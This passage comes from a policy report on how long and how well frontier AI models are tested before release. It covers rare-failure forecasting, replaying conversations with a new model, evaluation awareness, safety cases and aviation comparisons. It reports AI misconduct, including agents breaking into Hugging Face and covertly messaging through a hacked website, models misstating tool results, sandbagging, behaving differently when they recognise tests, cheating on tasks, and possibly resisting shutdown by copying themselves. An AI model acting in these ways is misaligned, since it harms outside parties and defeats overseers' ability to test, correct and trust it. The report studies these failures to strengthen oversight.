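|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | OpenAI agreed that the schedule was tight | No serious problem that anyone has reported | Released the model on time |
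| Flattering update, 2025 | None | A vague fault, which the automated tests and user trial missed | Released the update |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Two employees' account of executives' replies | Agents breaking the rules of the test | Continued testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI had planned an October release | Deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled the release |

OpenAI's tests of the flattering update didn't measure the flattery, and its managers then overrode the people who had sensed the problem. Information also got lost before the Hugging Face break-in. The team that saw the agents' messages in May had information that the leaders handling the July outage needed but didn't know about. The on-call staff in June did know about the messages, but made a judgement that turned out badly. Neither mistake resembles the kind of waiver the V-22's managers requested, because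 nobody had formally agreed to accept a known fault.

Critics can easily be too hard on people who ignored a weak warning. Suppose expert testers have doubts about ten of every 20 updates, always including the only one with a serious fault. A company that blocked all ten would cancel half of its updates, and nine of those ten would have had no serious fault. It would do better to investigate each doubt for a few days, for example by writing a test for the behaviour that bothered the testers. A fixed launch date makes this difficult even if every planned test finishes on time, because the company can't schedule the investigation until a tester raises the doubt.

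## Would more time before release reveal how a model will behave?

More time lets testers repeat failed runs, attempt longer tasks and look for rarer failures. It helps much less if the test is unlike real use, the tasks are too easy, the developer releases a different version, or the model detects that it is being tested. In those cases, another month of the same tests would mostly make the results more precise without making them a better guide to how the model will behave after release.

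### What more attempts can uncover

When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, testers can't immediately tell whether it lacks the skill or they asked in the wrong way. They find out through elicitation, which in its simplest form means repeating the task. If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, testers who try three times have a 14 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. With 60 attempts the chance rises to 95 per cent, and an attacker could make that many by leaving the model running overnight.

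The quality of the attempts matters too. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in long conversations, has one AI model play the user while another answers. When the researchers replaced a simulated user based on a DeepSeek model with one based on the stronger Astra, failures on one of the two measures rose from 10 to 31 per cent for a GLM model and from 17 to 42 per cent for a DeepSeek model, while the rate of flattery barely changed. The experiment tested how models treat users rather than whether they have dangerous skills, but a weak tester could similarly make a model look harmless. METR had a similar concern about its three-week test of o3.

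Some elicitation has to happen in sequence. Suppose an agent takes two days to attempt a break-in on a practice network, and testers need another day to discover that it failed because a tool crashed. They can run and diagnose one attempt in five days and three in ten. Running many copies at once doesn't help much, because testers need to understand one failure before they can improve the next attempt.

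Extra time also lets testers correct their own scores. In a revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had solved 11 problems on a web-research test in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks that made this possible and reran those problems, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The correction was tiny, but nobody could know that before the problems were rerun.

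### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million conversations, by the rule of three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict failures this rare from a much smaller test.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the 500th try. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. If testers try each prompt once and the model refuses them all, the prompts look equally harmless, but the elicitation probabilities show which are most likely to work.

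They convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then ln S is roughly aψ + b, a straight line with a negative slope a. In a set of n prompts, the most dangerous one is at about the point where S equals 1/n. Substituting this and solving for the score gives:

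ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a much larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 per cent work at least once in 10,000 tries and the best works once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter between the best in 100 prompts and the best in 1,000. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold rise in the number of prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 178 tries, the best of 100,000 once in 49, and the best of a million once in 18. Somebody would probably find a working prompt among the million within an afternoon, even though nothing in the original test looked alarming.

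To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances and tried them on Claude models. Forecasts of the worst result in 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72 per cent.

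A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it still separates a prompt that works once in 18 tries from one that works once in 10,000. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because it is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

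The method greatly reduces the sampling needed, but it assumes that people will write the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model's answers, or users who find new uses for a new model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Companies that already run a popular chatbot have a large supply of realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's records to estimate how a new model would behave with the same users. The researchers work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

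1. Choose random messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Delete the old reply and everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Audit the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI model count each known kind of misbehaviour. The rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count in the same way in real conversations and compare.

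They studied the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some of their best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
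|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

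The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it predicted that made-up facts would halve, and they became more common. Its forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual tests in seven.

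The simulation had a harder time improving on the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. It did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer on eight of the 11 behaviours where this happened. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify beforehand which behaviours they will affect.

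The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not made strictly before release. Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, improved their method after the model came out, and filed new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its real behaviour. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between their test software and the live ChatGPT service. Without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since dealt with what they suspect was the main cause.

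More sampling would not have corrected such errors. If a behaviour occurs five times in 100,000 replies, a simulation of 200,000 replies should contain ten cases, give or take about three. A simulation four times as large should contain 40, give or take about six, a worthwhile gain in precision. But if the test software suppresses the calculator trick, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often it happens there. Engineers could make better use of an extra week by making the software match the live service.

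The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that it would have revealed the calculator trick before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but the trick was fairly common and so easier to find.

The method can't cover several important cases:

- If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.
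- Old conversations contain requests that people made of the old model. A more capable model may attract requests that nobody has made before.
- The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation does not show how the user would have responded to it.
- The main study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's coding agent, and conversations with attached files.

Agents are especially difficult to simulate because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an untested model use the real ones could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time, among other aids. An AI judge choosing between a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one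 49.5 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

Outside evaluators rarely have such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chatbot study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they were based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to give an evaluator a rough estimate of common problems in a short testing window.

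### When the test is unlike real use

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an evaluation gap, in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings.

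The gap can also make models look more useful than they are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Some tests deliberately differ from ordinary use. Anthropic says its stress tests for agents look for the most concerning actions a model might take and don't measure how likely the opportunity is to arise. Running such a test for longer may uncover more bad behaviour, but it won't show how often users will encounter it.

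Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. The company is particularly critical of tests that ask a single question. In a passage quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it explains that people who want harmful information escalate gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

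Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless by itself. To test for this, Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

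Asking more single questions would not reveal this weakness. Long conversations take more time to generate and much more time to check, so extra days help. AI judges can speed up the checking, but Anthropic cautions that they may approve a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice, because the conversations they used already included the user's earlier messages, and most ChatGPT users are not persistently trying to make the model misbehave. A developer can estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a problem by simulating just the next reply, but has to simulate the attacker too if the concern is a determined attack.

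### When the model changes or the tasks are too easy

Testers sometimes spend their time on a model that the public never gets. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In that case, testing was more likely to overstate the released model's ability than to understate it, which is the safer error. But further training could also add a skill or remove a good habit, and a longer test of the early version would not reveal this. Testers therefore need some time with the final version.

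Behaviour can keep changing after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this.

Tests can also become too easy. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR could not say how far beyond that the model could go.

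If a model completes almost every task, running the same tasks again reveals little about its limits. Evaluators need harder tasks, which take a long time to prepare. For example, timing a skilled person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week per attempt. Evaluators can't do much of this in the few weeks before a release, so they have to start before they receive the model.

### When the model recognises the test

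A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include British government researchers, points out that the model may also behave worse, because it realises that its simulated actions have no consequences.

Most conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 per cent of cases in one group of tests for bad behaviour and 76 per cent in another, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. The rates in replayed conversations were much closer, within a factor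 of 2.6 of those in real use.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI show more evaluation awareness than their predecessors. Anthropic inspects models' internal activity during its automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of the audits, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. thezvi reported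 that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

There is some evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task they could cheat on. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

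If a model cheated at the same two rates in general and always recognised the test, testers would measure a cheating rate of about 7 per cent, while the rate for real users would be 34 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the testers' margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 runs, it would shrink to half a point, but their estimate would still be about 27 points too low.

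Other results suggest a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that remarking on being in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), eight out of ten models took part in a simulated marketplace scam when asked to. The models that suspected a test were mostly ones that did not take part, so the researchers thought suspicion might have made the results look slightly too safe. In nine conversations, Claude Opus noticed that the payment address ended in example.com.

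The most worrying possibility is that a model deliberately hides its behaviour or abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned a model might underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist discussed the Claude 4 system card and asked whether a deceptive model would not have produced much the same results.

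Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass their tests 95 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one that recognises the tests would pass 90 per cent of the time. If the model passes, their estimate should fall only to 9.5 per cent. They would learn almost nothing more by repeating the tests if a deceptive model would recognise them again.

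Better methods can help more than a longer test. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* introduced changes to make automated audits more realistic, so that models would find them harder to recognise as tests. Evaluators can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

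### What another week buys

An extra week is worth most when the testers already have a suitable test and are short of attempts.

| Risk | What an extra week buys | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Common faults, such as false claims about tools | Little, since a large simulation can measure them quickly | Faults that nobody thought to measure or audit for |
| Harmful answers to persistent users | A lot: longer conversations, better attacks and more checking | What attackers will invent after release |
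| Dangerous skills, such as hacking | A lot, if the tasks are hard enough | How far the model exceeds the hardest task |
| Very rare failures | A little more sampling, and a better forecast | Failures caused by new kinds of use |
| Deliberate deception | Very little from repeating recognisable tests | Whether a good result reflects the model's normal behaviour |

For rare failures, the benefit of more testing time depends on how rare they are. Suppose a developer can generate and check 200,000 replayed conversations a week. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, a second week raises the chance of seeing it from 18 to 33 per cent. If it occurs once in 10 million, the chance rises only from 2 to 4 per cent.

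## Which aviation and software practices can be applied to AI?

Airliners and online services go into use after fairly short tests because other practices make up for what the tests miss. Some of those practices depend on properties of aircraft or ordinary software that frontier models don't have. Others depend only on who makes the decisions and what they have to disclose, and AI companies could adopt them now.

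### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Aviation | Commercial software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to test against | Detailed, with tests for each requirement | Partial, but engineers know what each feature should do | Rules for some behaviour, nothing complete |
| Fixed version | Manufacturer freezes the design for official tests | Changes often, but engineers can identify and restore each version | Developer can freeze a checkpoint, but often keeps training |
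| Range of operating conditions | Manual sets limits on speed, weight and weather | Wide, but the product has a known purpose | Almost any request, often with tools |
| Known causes of failure | Mostly physical and well studied | Engineers can usually trace a failure to the code | Researchers can seldom trace a failure to one cause |
| Trained users | The law requires it | Depends on the employer | Rare |
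| Authority that can refuse release | The regulator | Usually only the company | Usually only the company |
| Reporting and investigation of accidents | Compulsory reports and an independent investigator | Mostly the company's own review | Some reporting laws, mostly voluntary investigations |
| Ability to withdraw a release | Regulator can ground the fleet | Minutes for an online service | Quick on the company's own computers, impossible for downloaded models |

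A developer can supply some of the missing properties by limiting what a product does. A tool that only sorts a hospital's letters has a clear purpose and a limited range of inputs, so engineers could test a frozen version much as EASA proposes for runway recognition. But customers pay for a general-purpose model because it does more than this, so the approach suits a narrow product built on a model better than the model itself.

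Causes of failure are harder to identify in AI. CrowdStrike's engineers traced their crash to a missing 21st input and corrected it, but when a model lies about its work, there is no equivalent line of code to correct. OpenAI's guidelines for such cases, described by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, call for experiments, such as removing one part of the training or rerunning the model many times from the same point, to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Researchers may learn enough to reduce the behaviour without being able to show that they have eliminated it.

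Governments have chosen not to create an authority that can block AI releases, though doing so is technically possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a "release gate", at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could go on sale. They could also order more tests or more training. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, American lawmakers proposed letting federal authorities halt models, and some also wanted accredited auditors to check the most powerful ones.

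### Release criteria and independent testers

TSB lowered a performance target after its internet banking failed to meet it. A company can make it harder to move a target this way by writing down, before testing starts, which results would stop a release. This practice is easy to apply to AI because it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that already set conditions for halting development or deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its existing framework, and the company's own rules therefore required stronger safeguards.

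Such criteria work only if they can be measured. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that nothing held them accountable if they wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers accept shared limits on how capable their models become until they can show adequate safeguards. But the proposal still left open the exact threshold and how to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

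Criteria also need a rule about retesting. Suppose a faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the developer retrains it after each failure without removing the fault, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. The developer should therefore disclose how many attempts it made, and use new tests each time so that the model can't pass by having learned the old ones.

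Testers are independent of the schedule if nobody who wants the launch can shorten their work, choose their questions or edit their findings. Recent arrangements meet this condition only in part. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but excluded some information, including the designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and that METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Evaluators who already work inside a company can prepare before a model is ready, which helps when testing time is short, but they still need the company's permission to be there.

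Government testing can lack independence too. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer and cost more, but different people would set the standard and assess the models.

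### Untested conditions, accidents and near misses

Pilots must keep within the limits in the aircraft's manual, so manufacturers don't have to test every condition. AI developers could similarly list the languages, tools and task lengths they haven't tested, and restrict the riskiest of these.

Groups of agents are a good candidate for the list. According to mitk.am's *Խուսափելով արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հետ կապված մղձավանջից* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell told British lawmakers that thousands of agents working together at Hugging Face had done what no single agent could, yet standard tests use only one AI system. A developer that has tested only single agents could say so and limit how many a customer can run together. A detailed list might show attackers where to look, so the developer could publish a summary and give the details to governments and evaluators.

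The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines, so it is free to criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations on a fatal mid-air collision "unacceptable", according to AVweb's *NTSB*. The board can't force the FAA to act, but the public at least learns that the two disagree.

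AI has no equivalent investigator. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May to exchange messages through it. The company had not disclosed this, and when Reuters reported it, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, according to mitk.am.

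OpenAI has since set its own deadlines. It allows six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complicated ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would go further and create a five-member federal board that could subpoena witnesses, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would review attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it might not have covered Hugging Face.

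Near misses could teach developers more than accidents, because they are more common and nobody has been hurt. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a confidential exchange of information about both. The security specialist Jacob Krell argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable part, since an agent that tests a barrier and fails to get past it never makes the news. *SAFE Working Group* notes that the Linux Foundation took NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as an example.

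To interpret accident counts, investigators also need to know how much the systems were used. American civil aviation had 1,507 accidents in 2010 and 1,201 in 2024, or about 6.6 and 4.5 per 100,000 flight hours, according to figures in Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. The number of accidents fell by a fifth even though flight hours rose. If an AI company reports six incidents one month and 12 the next, its agents may have become less reliable, or they may have done twice as much work. Companies would have to publish the number of agent hours or tasks before anyone could tell which.

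### Where staged rollout fails

Staged rollout works well for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, if its faults are visible and reversible. It fails for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be downloaded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts publishing the weights as a form of deployment, but unlike the other forms, it cannot be rolled back. A developer can first offer the model through its own service for a few weeks. This will reveal faults in ordinary use, but not what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

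Some harm is also done before anyone can react. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software finding a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. An agent that copies a confidential database in ten minutes would finish 50 minutes before staff had to pause it. A small rollout reduces the number of such thefts but not the loss to each victim.

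An AI system may be harder to withdraw than ordinary software such as a banking app, whose rollback plan doesn't have to allow for the software resisting. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models may resist being shut down by copying themselves or disabling the switch.

Finally, the rollout may start too late. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some of the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Company staff use such a model first, and if it has internet access, it can harm outsiders while only staff are using it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, counted a dozen or so incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions, including attempts to breach American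 government websites. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only "in some cases". To protect outsiders, a staged rollout has to start when anyone first gives the model tools, even if that happens during training.

### Why copied hours could mislead

Sceptics can argue that certification works for aircraft because they change slowly and engineers understand the physics. A wing that holds a load in a test will hold a smaller load applied in the same way, so one test covers many conditions. But an AI model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the user changes a few words. When an aircraft is modified, the unchanged parts can keep their approval, whereas retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour.

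A rule that every model must pass 300 hours of tests would therefore copy a number without the reasons for it. It might even do harm if customers stopped checking the model's work because it had been certified. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a similar danger, "paper safety", in which safety documents become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, thought the problem was more fundamental than particular rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agreed and argued that people determined to get round a rule will always find a way.

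This is a strong argument against copying aviation's flight hours, code coverage or failure probabilities. It is a much weaker argument against independent investigation or criteria fixed in advance, because neither depends on slow change or physics. Bad culture can undermine these practices too, but managers will find it harder to ignore a warning that an outsider can publish.

### An argument instead of a checklist

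Some safety engineers would replace a fixed list of tests with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

The developer of a coding agent might claim that the agent won't break into other companies' networks. The developer could argue that the agent isn't capable of it. A low score on hacking tests supports this argument if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the agent's full ability. If the score is high, the developer has to argue instead that barriers would stop the agent, and needs evidence about those barriers. A checklist would record the hacking test as complete in both cases.

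Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have mostly adopted a weak version, which argues just before release that a model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft don't crash. They want developers to start the argument before training and continue it until they retire the model. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, objects that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks as the work proceeds.

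OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves in this direction. It proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the guidelines, according to 卜:

- The documentation covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it.
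- Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- If a newly discovered weakness might invalidate the case, the company prepares to pause every run it affects.

The dissent protects well against paper safety because somebody has the job of finding fault. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He considered the proposal far better than current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced model.

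OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A safety case also has no set length, so a team with a deadline can always write a shorter one. Reviewers need to be able to keep sending back inadequate drafts, even if that delays the launch.

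### What drug trials add

The opinion article in Observer compares AI models with new drugs. It argues that laboratories can keep developing dangerous compounds as fast as they like because safety testing separates experiments from public use, and that AI companies could likewise slow the release of models without slowing research.

The comparison partly answers the sceptics' point about physics. Regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work, because trials compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. AI developers could run similar controlled comparisons and choose the outcome to measure before each trial begins. But a model may change every few weeks, while patients buy the same drug that the trial tested. Unlike an experimental drug, an AI system can also act outside its test environment. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from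 one, and controls on release alone would not have prevented that.

### Two release plans for one coding agent

A hypothetical coding agent reads a company's software, writes changes, runs commands and installs packages from the internet. Customers will give it a million tasks a day. Its developer mainly fears that it will delete a customer's live data or write code that attackers can exploit.

| | Aviation-style programme | Software-style programme |
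|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List permitted tasks and tools, and rate the harm from each failure | Write automated tests, and set the error rates that trigger a rollback |
| Version | Freeze it, and reassess it after retraining | Replace it whenever a better one passes |
| Main evidence | 300,000 checked tasks and analysis of a separate barrier | Use by staff, then 1 per cent of customers' tasks for a week |
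| Users | Practise on work with planted errors | Read a notice about new features |
| Approval | Outside authority | Product team |
| What it would miss | Unlisted uses, and changes in the tools and packages the agent relies on | Slow, hidden or irreversible harm |

Under the aviation-style programme, 300,000 tasks without a deletion would show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent deletes live data less than once in 100,000 tasks. That still allows up to ten deletions a day. The developer therefore adds a separate program that blocks deletion commands. If this program misses one command in 1,000, independently of the agent's mistakes, the limit falls to about one deletion every 100 days. But the agent and the blocker may well fail on the same unusual tasks.

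A computer can check for deletions, but a skilled reviewer has to judge whether the code is secure. At ten minutes a task, reviewing all 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about a month for 300 people. The developer would have to repeat much of this review after retraining, so it would be tempted to describe each new version as a minor change.

The software-style programme is much cheaper. In one week, a 1 per cent rollout covers 70,000 tasks, so a fault that affects one task in 10,000 should occur about seven times. If the fault crashes the customer's program, engineers will probably notice and roll back the agent. But if it is a security weakness that takes 90 days on average to discover, there is only about a one in four chance that anybody finds any of the seven during the trial. After full release, the agent adds 100 such weaknesses a day, and rolling it back won't remove them from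 customers' software.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company takes models from training to its coding agent Codex, a process that combines parts of both programmes. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The reviews resemble certification, except that the company and its own board committee carry them out.

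The developer of the imaginary agent could also combine the two approaches. It could keep the list of permitted tools and the deletion blocker, then have reviewers read some of the code from the 1 per cent rollout, if customers agree. Reviewers would need to read the code from about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance that it contains at least one of the security weaknesses. This review would use real tasks and take 5,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the aviation-style programme.

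## Should there be a minimum testing period, and before which step?

No law in the United States or the European Union sets a minimum number of days for testing a frontier model. Several proposals would require between 10 and 90 days, but before different steps. Some would delay the public release, while others would stop a company's own staff from using a new model, or only from using it to build the next one. The choice of step matters at least as much as the number of days, because a wait before release can't prevent harm that a model does while only staff are using it.

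### Periods in force and proposed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to assess a model's most serious risks before putting it on the European market, so the 20 days should fall before release.

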